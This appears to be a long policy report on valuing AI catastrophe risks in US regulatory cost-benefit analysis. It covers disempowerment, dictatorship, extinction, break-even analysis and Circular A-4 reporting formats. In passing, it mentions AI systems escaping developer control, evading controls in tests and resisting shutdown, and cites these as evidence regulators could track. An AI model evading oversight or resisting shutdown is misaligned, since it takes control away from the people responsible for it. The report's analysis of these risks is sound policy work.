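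An agency couldn't use the 25% directly in a domestic analysis, because the forecast leaves open which countries would change. If exactly two did and all eight were equally likely, the United States would be one of them in a quarter of cases, which puts its own probability at about 6%. The forecast also leaves open how long authoritarian rule would last, and ten years of it would be a much smaller loss than permanent rule.

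A death count would include part of the harm from losing democracy. Research comparing countries finds that democracies are better at preventing early deaths, and economists have estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% over roughly 30 years. An agency could price both effects with its usual methods, but it would still have no figure for what people lose when they can no longer choose their government, even if they stay healthy and prosperous.

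Very low well-being is a separate loss from dictatorship, since a dictatorship might keep most people comfortable and a democracy might fail to. The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk included average well-being below 4 out of 10 in its widest set of bad outcomes. An agency that counted only deaths would rank a future in which everyone lives in misery above one in which a single person dies early and everyone else lives well.

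A death count also leaves out the people who would never be born, because it covers only those alive when the catastrophe happens. Extinction today would count as about 8.2 billion deaths, whether humanity would otherwise have lasted another century or another million years.

### Two rules compared

Suppose an agency can afford only one of two rules, each costing $100 million. The first would lower the chance of permanent but nonlethal disempowerment from 3% to 2%. The second would prevent a fault in hospital software that has a 20% chance of killing 50 people.

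Each rule costs $100 million. The first reduces the risk of disempowerment but prevents no expected deaths, so it shows a net loss of $100 million. The second prevents ten expected deaths, worth $141 million at HHS's central value of a statistical life (VSL), so it shows a net benefit of $41 million. When only deaths count, the first rule would fail the cost-benefit test even if it removed the whole risk of disempowerment for one dollar.

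Placing even a small value on self-government would reverse the ranking. The first rule covers its cost if avoiding permanent disempowerment is worth $10 billion to the country, or about $29 per resident, and it ranks above the hospital rule if avoiding disempowerment is worth about $41 per resident. Most people would probably pay far more than that, but the standard calculation doesn't include this value.

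### Parfit's comparison of 99% and 100%

The philosopher Derek Parfit ended his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the reference entry *Derek Parfit*, everyone ranks these in that order, from best to worst, but people disagree about which of the two gaps is larger. Parfit expected most people to say the gap between peace and the 99% war, but he thought it was the gap between the two wars, because humanity could recover from a 99% loss.

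Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. A count of deaths alone gives the opposite ranking. With 8.2 billion people alive, going from peace to 99% adds about 8.1 billion deaths, while going from 99% to 100% adds 82 million. In the United States, if Americans face the same risk as everyone else, that last 1% adds 3.4 million deaths, valued at $48 trillion, to a loss of more than $4,700 trillion. An agency that counted only deaths would therefore treat extinction as 1% worse than a catastrophe that 1% of people survive. Rendall, who writes on population ethics, quotes an estimate that extinction would be "something like a million times worse".

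#### How people judge the comparison

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst, usually more than four-fifths of the sample, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

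Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, they read that if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who thought the gap between 80% and 100% was greater.

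| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they answer without prompting. Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the deaths and forget the long-term consequences. The sterility version supports this for the British sample, but the increase in the US sample was too small to rule out chance. The reminder had a clear effect in both countries, but it asked people to consider the long term, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

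The 19% in the US sample doesn't show that the public accepts a death count as the measure of loss. By deaths alone, the gap between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people is four times the gap between 80% and 100%, so extinction is 25% worse than the 80% catastrophe. Someone who thought extinction was 90% worse would still call the first gap greater. The experiment shows which gap people find larger but not by how much, so it can't be used to set a weight for extinction.

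### Whether to count people who would never exist

Many philosophers think that people who never come into existence lose nothing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't harmed that child, because there is no child to harm. By the same reasoning, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations isn't bad for anyone.

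Policies also affect who is born. Suppose a government allows pollution that makes life worse in 200 years, and the policy changes so many lives that the people alive then would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. A strict person-affecting view then implies that the pollution harmed none of them, which most people find hard to accept.

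Another difficulty comes from what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the common intuition that we have strong reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but little or no reason to create someone whose life would be happy. If miserable future lives count against continuing the species and happy ones count for nothing, then any future with some miserable lives looks worse than extinction. People who hold the intuition usually don't want to accept that conclusion, but they need a further argument to avoid it.

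An agency could give no weight to people who would never be born and still count the harms of disempowerment or dictatorship, because people born under a permanent dictatorship will exist and their lives can go badly.

#### How much the answer changes the total

Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds that if a government treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. Most people's concern for future generations is limited, so a democratic government couldn't base its policy on that premise.

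Counting future lives could make the cost of extinction extreme, as a rough calculation shows. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives. If each counts as much as a life today, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million expected lives. At $14.1 million per life, that reduction is worth $141 trillion, almost five times US GDP.

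At the discount rates agencies use, however, the problem shrinks considerably. Suppose the US population stays at 340 million and a year of life keeps the same value. HHS treats a 40-year-old's remaining life as 23.1 discounted years at a 3% rate. An endless succession of people living in that person's place would live 33.3 discounted years (1 ÷ 0.03). Counting every future American would therefore raise the cost of extinction by about 44%. At 7%, the figures are 13.7 and 14.3 years, a difference of about 4%.

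At a 1% rate, the cost would triple. OMB's 2003 text lets agencies show results at a lower rate when a rule has important effects across generations, so an agency could report that figure too. But many philosophers object to discounting lives just because they are distant in time, and without discounting the total is limited only by the length of humanity's future. The agency's choice of discount rate may therefore matter more than its position on population ethics.

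### Attempts to price these losses

Researchers have tried to measure how much people value democracy, personal freedom, escaping very bad health, and preventing extinction. None set out to value a permanent worldwide loss, but an agency looking for a figure would probably start with their work.

#### Free elections

For *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States in late 2021 and early 2022. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied at random in whether they had free elections, whether they had public health insurance, whether effort mattered more than connections, how unequal incomes were, how rich the society was, and how much the respondent would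 earn.

The researchers varied income and elections independently, so they could compare how much each raised a society's rating. By this comparison, the average American would need an extra 219% of average income, or about $13,200 a month, to accept a society without free elections. The figures were 236% in France and 168% in Brazil. French respondents would need an extra 200% to give up public health insurance, while Americans would need only 54%.

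When two societies were otherwise identical, about three-quarters of respondents preferred the one with elections. Around a fifth leaned against democracy, most of them weakly. Even so, the model predicted that most people would choose a society without elections only if incomes rose about fivefold or more.

The American figure is $158,000 a year per adult, or $42 trillion a year for roughly 267 million adults, which is well above US GDP. The $158,000 is the extra income people would demand for giving up elections, although Adserà and colleagues call it willingness to pay. Someone who earns $72,000 a year, the average in the survey, couldn't pay that much. As with large risks of death, the amount people could pay is the better basis for an agency's main estimate.

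The researchers also had to extrapolate far beyond the incomes they tested. The societies they offered Americans had incomes from $4,800 to $7,500 a month, so any two differed by at most $2,700, about a fifth of the compensation the researchers calculated. If extra income matters less as people get richer, the true compensation would be higher.

Most importantly, respondents were judging one society without elections in a world that presumably had other societies. They could imagine emigrating or the regime eventually falling, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship would rule out both. Humanity might also be disempowered but keep its elections, in which case the survey's question would not measure what people had lost.

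#### Personal freedom

Economists have studied how much people lose when courts take away their freedom before trial. *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (2011) uses data from a randomized bail experiment in Philadelphia to estimate that a typical felony defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom.

That is about $11 a day, or $4,100 a year. At the same rate, jailing every American for a year would cost them $1.4 trillion, or 5% of GDP, which is far too low to believe. Defendants who can't raise bail often have little money, so what they would pay partly reflects how little they have. The study also describes its estimates of the best bail levels as imprecise.

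In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson compared time in jail directly with being the victim of a crime, without using dollar values. They asked people questions such as how much jail time would be as bad as a burglary. The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class.

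Jail is a poor model for disempowerment. A jail term ends, it affects one person while everyone else remains free, and much of its harm comes from lost work, separation from family and danger inside the jail. People in a disempowered society might keep their jobs and homes and move about as they liked.

The method would transfer better than the results. A survey could ask what risk of death people would accept to avoid permanent disempowerment, and the agency could then use the VSL to convert the answers to dollars. If the median answer were 10%, the first of the two rules above, which cuts the probability of disempowerment by one percentage point, would be worth as much as preventing 340,000 deaths (0.01 × 0.10 × 340 million), or $4.8 trillion. The 10% is invented, and respondents would struggle to imagine disempowerment. Someone willing to accept any risk of death to keep human control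 would have no finite answer.

#### Health states worse than death

Health economists score a year of life at 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and some states score below zero. To find these scores, interviewers ask people to imagine ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. If someone considers that equally as good as six years in full health followed by death, the ten years in the bad state are equivalent to losing four years of full health. Dividing that loss by ten gives a score of −0.4 for each year in the bad state.

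In the US scoring of the EQ-5D-5L, a widely used health questionnaire, having extreme problems with pain, mood, movement, self-care and everyday activities gives the lowest possible score, about −0.57. A person who falls from full health to this state loses 1.57 points a year, compared with one point for death. At HHS's value of about $611,000 per life-year, the loss is about $959,000 a year. An agency could use such scores to show that some futures with no deaths may be worse than futures with many deaths.

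But the scores cover only bodily and mental health, so they leave out tyranny and the loss of meaning. The people who supply them are mostly imagining states they have never been in. Researchers also have no agreed way to convert a well-being rating of 4 out of 10 into a health score, because they haven't settled which point on the well-being scale is as bad as death. The method's lowest possible score is −1, because respondents have only ten good years to give up. A regulation that used negative scores would also count an early death as a benefit for anyone whose score was below zero.

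#### Payments for future generations

No market puts a price on the existence of later generations, but surveys about extinction come close to measuring what people would pay for it. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans what share of global income the world should spend on reducing extinction risks. The median answer was 11%, while the median guess for current spending was 2%. In a later survey, people most strongly endorsed three reasons for thinking extinction bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die.

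Respondents would also be protecting themselves and their families, so the 11% isn't a payment for future generations alone. They also weren't offering their own money. When 251 other Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. People who considered extinction by itself gave it a much higher priority than people who ranked it against other issues.

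Answers about probability were just as unstable. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's top priority. The median answer was 20%, but 9.5% among people who had first considered the deaths of everyone in a city of one million. Their preferences between preventing extinction and addressing other issues hardly changed. An agency that based a dollar value on such answers could roughly halve or double it by changing the order of the questions.

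In Jones's economic model, any value placed on future generations is added to the value of a person's own remaining life, so if the two were equal, the benefit of lowering the risk would double. He sets the value for future generations to zero in his baseline because choosing a number raises difficult philosophical questions. Shulman and Thornley would let people alive today decide how much to spend on future generations, based on what they are willing to pay. Their example is refuges that would help civilization recover after a disaster, which do little for people alive today but could matter greatly later. They argue that governments should fund such projects if voters want to pay for them. An agency could use this approach without deciding the moral status of people who don't exist.

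### The case for counting only deaths

An agency may have no authority to act on these losses. The state laws and the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act define catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. A peaceful takeover by an AI that had escaped its developer's control might not meet any of those thresholds. Courts could ask why an agency with a mandate for public safety had assigned a dollar value to democracy. Officials might also abuse such a value, since they could justify almost any rule by claiming that it made dictatorship slightly less likely.

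Deaths alone may also be enough to justify action. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on concern for the distant future. This is plausible where the same measures protect both people alive today and later generations, as better control over AI systems that might kill billions of people would.

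The argument is weaker for disempowerment. A safeguard against a violent takeover may do nothing to stop institutions from gradually handing decisions to AI until they can't take them back. The first of the two rules above addresses only this gradual loss of control, so a large benefit from preventing deaths in other scenarios wouldn't help it pass a cost-benefit test.

### Whether handing decisions to AI is a loss

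Some people would welcome at least part of what others call disempowerment. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, keeping humans in charge would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

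Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Castro reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he favors surrendering human free will. Amodei said the Axios article had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its reporting. Mills notes an earlier remark by Amodei that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which implies that they value control apart from the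 quality of the decisions.

Counting only deaths would settle this dispute in favor of handing control to AI, without any argument about whether losing control matters. If AI control of some public system saved 1,000 lives a year, the benefit would be counted as $14.1 billion and the loss of human control as zero. To value that loss, an agency would first have to describe it precisely enough for people to judge. Letting AI drive cars under laws that voters can change isn't permanent disempowerment, because people can reverse the decision. A survey should therefore tell respondents which decisions AI would make, whether people had agreed to this, and whether they could reverse it.

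## How an analysis can report losses it cannot price

Surveys may never produce a price for permanent disempowerment that an agency could defend, but the agency would still have to report the loss. Many agencies already issue rules whose effects they can't price. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, OMB reviewed 30 major rules in fiscal year 2023 that did more than redirect federal funds, and agencies quantified neither costs nor benefits for 11 of them.

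### What Circular A-4 asks for

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB prefers that agencies report effects in dollars, then in physical units, and then in words. In its example of a rule on water pollution, an agency that can't price cleaner water can still report how many miles of stream become better for boating and how much the game fish population grows. The agency should also report the timing and likelihood of these effects and avoid counting any of them twice.

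When an agency can describe a benefit but not quantify it, it should discuss the strengths and limits of the evidence. If the benefit affects the choice of policy, the agency should explain that choice. It should also list every unquantified effect in a summary table and mark the most important ones, considering how certain, large and reversible each is.

Either set of instructions could apply to permanent disempowerment. If experts estimate that a rule lowers the probability of disempowerment by 0.01 percentage points, the agency can multiply that reduction by 340 million Americans and report 34,000 expected cases prevented, just as it would report expected deaths. Without such an estimate, the agency can only describe the loss. In the summary table, disempowerment would rank near the top for size and irreversibility but near the bottom for certainty.

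Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) has wording that an agency could adapt for a disaster it can't quantify. The agency would summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the outcome with methods that scientists generally accept. It would have to cover catastrophes even if they seemed unlikely, provided the analysis didn't rest on "pure conjecture". An account of disempowerment that drew on observed behavior, such as AI systems evading controls in tests, would meet this condition more easily than one based only on a hypothetical scenario.

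#### What the 2023 revision changed

The restored 2003 text says that agencies should carry out a break-even analysis when unpriced effects are likely to be important, whereas OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) said only that they may consider one. But the 2023 version gave more help with catastrophes. In it, OMB suggested calculating how far a rule would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophic event to justify its cost, and warned agencies not to imply that the answer was certain. OMB also encouraged them to outline the research that would let them price an effect in future. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) notes that OMB added a late instruction to place the table of unpriced effects prominently. Agencies can still do all of this under the 2003 text.

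The 2023 version also discouraged agencies from measuring the full value of human dignity or civil liberties by what individuals would pay. Kenkel, who reviewed the draft, objected that its treatment of unpriced effects departed from standard practice. The 2003 text has no such warning, so an agency could now try to price self-government. It includes personal freedom and democratic aspirations among the possible reasons to regulate, which gives an agency grounds to discuss disempowerment even without pricing it.

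### Working out a break-even value

To find the break-even value, an agency sets the benefit equal to the cost and solves for the missing price:

break-even value per person = (cost − priced benefits) ÷ (cut in probability × number of people)

Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and lowers the probability of nonlethal disempowerment by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The agency takes three steps:

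1. Subtract the benefits it can price from the cost. This rule has none, so $10 billion remains.
2. Multiply the cut in probability by the population: 0.0001 × 340 million = 34,000.
3. Divide the remaining cost by the result: $10 billion ÷ 34,000 ≈ $294,000.

The rule breaks even if avoiding disempowerment is worth about $294,000 per person, roughly 3% of a $10 million VSL. Equivalently, since the rule costs each American about $29, it breaks even if the average person would pay that much to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000. An agency should publish both figures, since readers may find one alarming and the other trivial.

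Existing prices for related losses fall on both sides of the $294,000 threshold. The $4,100 a year from the Philadelphia bail study comes to about $95,000 over 40 years at a 3% discount rate. The $158,000 a year that Americans would demand for giving up elections passes the threshold within two years.

#### How the answer moves

The next table shows the break-even value, and that value as a share of a $10 million VSL, for a smaller cut in probability and for rules that also prevent deaths. Each expected death prevented offsets $10 million of the cost.

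| Cut in probability of disempowerment | No deaths prevented | 340 expected deaths prevented | 850 expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $294,000 (2.9%) | $194,000 (1.9%) | $44,000 (0.4%) |
| 0.001 percentage points | $2.94 million (29%) | $1.94 million (19%) | $441,000 (4.4%) |

If the cut in risk is ten times smaller, the break-even value is ten times larger, or $2.94 million. That is more than the $1.67 million that a typical person in the earlier example consumes in a lifetime. The value is still possible because, like the VSL, it is a rate for small changes in risk. Each person would still pay only $29, but would get a smaller cut in risk, 1 in 100,000.

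If the rule prevents 1,000 expected deaths, that benefit alone covers its cost, and the value of avoiding disempowerment no longer affects the result. A reduction of about six in a million in the probability of a catastrophe that kills 48% of Americans would prevent that many expected deaths. Break-even values therefore matter most for rules aimed at a gradual, nonlethal loss of control.

If disempowerment would happen 25 years from now, the threshold rises from $294,000 per person to about $616,000 at a 3% discount rate and $1.6 million at 7%.

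To choose how strict to make a rule, an agency also needs the break-even value of each extra step. Suppose a stricter version costs $30 billion and cuts the probability by 0.015 percentage points. It breaks even if avoiding disempowerment is worth $588,000 per person. But the $20 billion it costs beyond the cheaper version cuts the probability by only another 0.005 points, so that step breaks even at $1.18 million per person. Someone who values avoiding disempowerment at $800,000 per person should prefer the cheaper version, even though the benefits of both versions exceed their costs.

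#### Two unknowns

If an agency had a value for avoiding disempowerment, it could also work backward from a rule's cost to the cut in probability that would justify it. At $1 million per person, the $10 billion rule would need to cut the probability by about 0.003 percentage points.

When both numbers are missing, the agency can show the combinations that break even. OMB's 2023 example is a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and has $190 million in priced benefits. The pollution also makes 100,000 people miss two days of work or school each. The rule would cover the remaining $10 million if it prevented all of those days and each was worth $50, half of them at $100, or a tenth of them at $500. For the AI rule, the cut in probability multiplied by the value per person must come to $29. The calculation shows which combinations pass, but not which one is true.

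### How agencies have used it

Break-even analysis is more convincing when an agency can estimate at least the value of preventing each harm or the number of harms a rule would prevent. In 2012, the Justice Department required prisons to take steps against rape. Masur and Posner (2016) recount in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* that the department put the cost at $468.5 million a year and estimated the value of preventing a rape, but not how many rapes the rule would prevent. It calculated instead that the rule would break even with roughly 1,700 fewer victims a year, less than 1% of the number it believed there were. Readers could judge whether such a small reduction was likely, and later surveys of inmates could help test it.

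The department had the opposite problem with its 2010 disability access standards. One requirement gave wheelchair users more space beside toilets, and the benefits the department could price fell short of the costs. It could estimate how often people would use the space, but not what they would pay for greater independence and less humiliation. It found that the requirement would break even if these unpriced benefits were worth just under 5 cents a visit in toilet rooms with doors that open outward, and about $2.20 where they open inward. Few people would think 5 cents too much. But Masur and Posner note that the department also left some costs unquantified, and including them would raise the break-even values.

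Rules against terrorism are harder to analyze because agencies know neither the chance of an attack nor how much a rule would lower it. OMB's *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003) asked the public how to improve the analysis of homeland security rules. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security used break-even analysis for its proposed REAL ID standards for driver's licenses, which it expected to cost about $2.3 billion a year. If an attack on the scale of September 11 caused $64 billion in immediate losses, the rule would have to lower the yearly probability of such an attack by 3.6 percentage points to break even. If longer-term losses brought the total to $375 billion, a reduction of 0.6 points would be enough.

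Those thresholds also imply a minimum level of risk. A rule can't lower the yearly probability of an attack by 3.6 percentage points unless that probability is at least 3.6%, or about one such attack every 28 years. A reader who thought attacks were rarer could reject the rule on the narrower measure of losses without estimating how much the driver's license requirements would reduce the risk.

An AI agency could make its own threshold easier to judge in the same way. If the probability of nonlethal disempowerment is 2.5%, half of the 5% median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, a cut of 0.01 percentage points removes 1/250 of the risk. If the probability is 0.05%, the rule has to remove a fifth of the risk to achieve the same cut, which is a much stronger claim.

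### Whether break-even analysis hides a guess

An agency that issues a rule after a break-even analysis has in effect decided that the missing value is above the threshold. Masur and Posner want agencies to state the valuations behind such decisions. They examined the major rules issued from 2010 to 2013 and concluded that agencies could usually have priced at least some of the benefits and costs they left out. They think the omissions almost certainly hide some rules that are too strict and others that are too weak. By their reasoning, officials who approve a rule with a threshold of $294,000 must think the true figure is higher, and they should say what they think it is.

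Masur and Posner would let agencies guess, drawing on their staff's experience, if they plan how to test their estimates after the rule takes effect, revise them as evidence comes in, and use figures consistent with those of other agencies.

Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA when the Justice Department issued the prison rule, defends break-even analysis in a 2014 article, *The Limits of Quantification*. He accepts that a threshold alone may not settle a decision, but argues that an agency can often set upper or lower bounds on the unquantified benefit, or compare it with something that already has a price, such as a statistical life. Where the agency can do neither, the public can still see from the threshold which assumption would justify the rule. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) similarly treats the final decision as a value judgment for the president and presidential appointees,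 and break-even analysis as one way to help them make it.

Sunstein also distinguishes degrees of ignorance in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. An agency may know only a range for a probability or, more rarely, may know the possible outcomes but be unable to assign them probabilities. A guess is useful when a known range limits it, but when no probabilities can be assigned, it may reflect little more than who made it.

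For AI, the more dangerous guess is how much a rule cuts the probability. An agency that doubled its assumed cut from 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points would halve the break-even value. If people thought disempowerment as bad as death, the $10 billion rule would break even with a cut of only three in a million, which almost any AI rule might achieve. No later evidence could prove the agency wrong in either case, so Masur and Posner's first condition is nearly impossible to meet directly, although an agency could track related evidence, such as how often AI systems resist shutdown in tests.

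Their demand for consistency is more practical. If the government adopted one AI rule that broke even at $294,000 per person and rejected another that broke even at $50,000, it would have to explain the difference. A public list of each rule's break-even value would show such conflicts without requiring anyone to agree on a price. The agency should also publish the forecasts behind each cut in probability, so critics can substitute their own.

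### When readers treat an unpriced benefit as zero

In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against EPA's limits on mercury from power plants, which would have cost $9.6 billion a year. EPA had described many kinds of harm from mercury, including damage to the heart, the immune system and wildlife. But it had priced only the harm to children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant, at about $5 million. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that it wasn't rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for "a few dollars" in benefits.

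The Court ruled against EPA because the agency had decided to regulate without considering cost. Masur and Posner nevertheless believe that the ratio of 1,920 to 1 influenced the Court, and that EPA's failure to price the other harms was therefore fatal, even though it had described them for pages. EPA had also estimated $37 billion to $90 billion a year in benefits, mostly because the same controls would remove fine particles, but the majority compared the cost with the mercury benefits alone.

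#### EPA and fine particles in 2026

EPA no longer prices the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, but its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied the turbine rule, describes the health effects in words, from asthma to early death, and estimates the change in emissions. After the change, a New York Times headline put EPA's value of human life at "Zero Dollars", though the analysis assigns no such value. An EPA spokesperson told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that declining to price a health effect isn't the same as not valuing it.

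The omission didn't determine the turbine limits either. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act bases these limits on the best proven technology, considering its cost, but doesn't direct EPA to weigh that cost against health benefits. Regulatory impact analyses come from executive orders that courts don't enforce. An agency regulating AI would need to know whether its statute made costs and benefits part of the legal test. If it did, as in the mercury case, an unpriced loss could be a legal weakness as well as a gap in the analysis.

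Even so, EPA's turbine analysis reports net savings for industry of $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate, but no dollar figure for health effects. EPA also estimated tons of pollution but not deaths or illnesses, although under Circular A-4, agencies should report the numbers they have even when they can't put a dollar value on an effect.

Emissions totals in tons are hard to interpret. EPA expects the rule to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. But its yearly figures for 2027 to 2032 add up to anything from a cut of 765 tons to an increase of 220, so the tables don't establish whether the rule helps or harms health over the period. Readers also can't work out how harmful each extra ton would have to be to cancel the savings, because the savings include fuel over each turbine's 30-year life, while the emissions figures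 stop in 2032.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, says that EPA will now ignore the value of lives saved. Hubbell and Krupnick predict more cautiously that leaving out benefits will tilt analyses toward weaker rules. They also show how prominent the dollar figures used to be. EPA began its 2024 announcement of a stricter particle standard by citing up to 4,500 early deaths prevented and $46 billion in net benefits. Readers would overlook disempowerment more easily than fine particles, because they have no earlier analyses from which to tell that a large benefit is missing.

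### Three ways to report AI risk

In an invented example, a rule costs $10 billion, prevents 340 expected US deaths, each valued at $10 million, and lowers the probability of nonlethal disempowerment by 0.01 percentage points.

#### A single dollar total

The rule has priced benefits of $3.4 billion and a net cost of $6.6 billion. This summary is short and makes the rule easy to compare with others. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden 2019) opens with an earlier remark by Masur and Posner that quantification makes decisions "relatively automatic". Here the automatic decision would be to reject the rule, and readers could not tell from the total that the analysis had valued self-government at zero. They also could not tell whether the 340 deaths come from many small accidents or a slight chance of extinction.

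#### A total with break-even values beside it

The agency could instead report a net cost of $6.6 billion and add that the rule breaks even if avoiding disempowerment is worth $194,000 per person. Readers can then see that the decision depends on an unpriced loss, and how large that loss would have to be. But the $194,000 figure assumes the rule cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, so the agency should also show the result for a smaller cut. If the rule cuts the risk by 0.001 points, the break-even value is $1.94 million per person.

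This format also works poorly when there are several unpriced losses. If the rule also made lasting authoritarian government less likely, the two benefits together would have to be worth at least the $6.6 billion. The agency could calculate a separate threshold for each benefit by assuming the other was worth nothing, but readers might then think the rule had to meet both thresholds.

#### A table of separate outcomes

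The agency could also list each outcome on its own line. The outcomes must not overlap, so the line for the death of a tenth of the population leaves out extinction, and the line for disempowerment leaves out cases with mass deaths.

| Outcome | Cut in probability | Expected deaths prevented | Dollar value | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.5 in a million | 170 | $1.7 billion | No |
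| Death of a tenth of the population | 5 in a million | 170 | $1.7 billion | Probably |
| Permanent disempowerment without mass deaths | 100 in a million | 0 | Not priced | No |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not priced | Unclear |

The first two lines have the same dollar value, but only one describes extinction, which would prevent all future generations. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than its death toll suggests can give that line more weight. The last line records a loss the agency has no numbers for, so the analysis still includes it.

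However, the table provides no way to convert one kind of loss into another, so two officials could read it and reach opposite decisions without either having to state how bad they thought disempowerment would be. A long table can also give a speculative outcome the same space as a well-supported one, so each line needs a note on its evidence.

The formats work best together. The 2003 circular already calls for an accounting statement with separate places for benefits in dollars, in other units and in words, and the table of outcomes would fit that structure. The agency could put the $6.6 billion net cost and the $194,000 break-even value in the same sentence of its summary, with the table directly below. If the break-even value appeared only in an appendix, reporters and judges would probably quote only the $6.6 billion.
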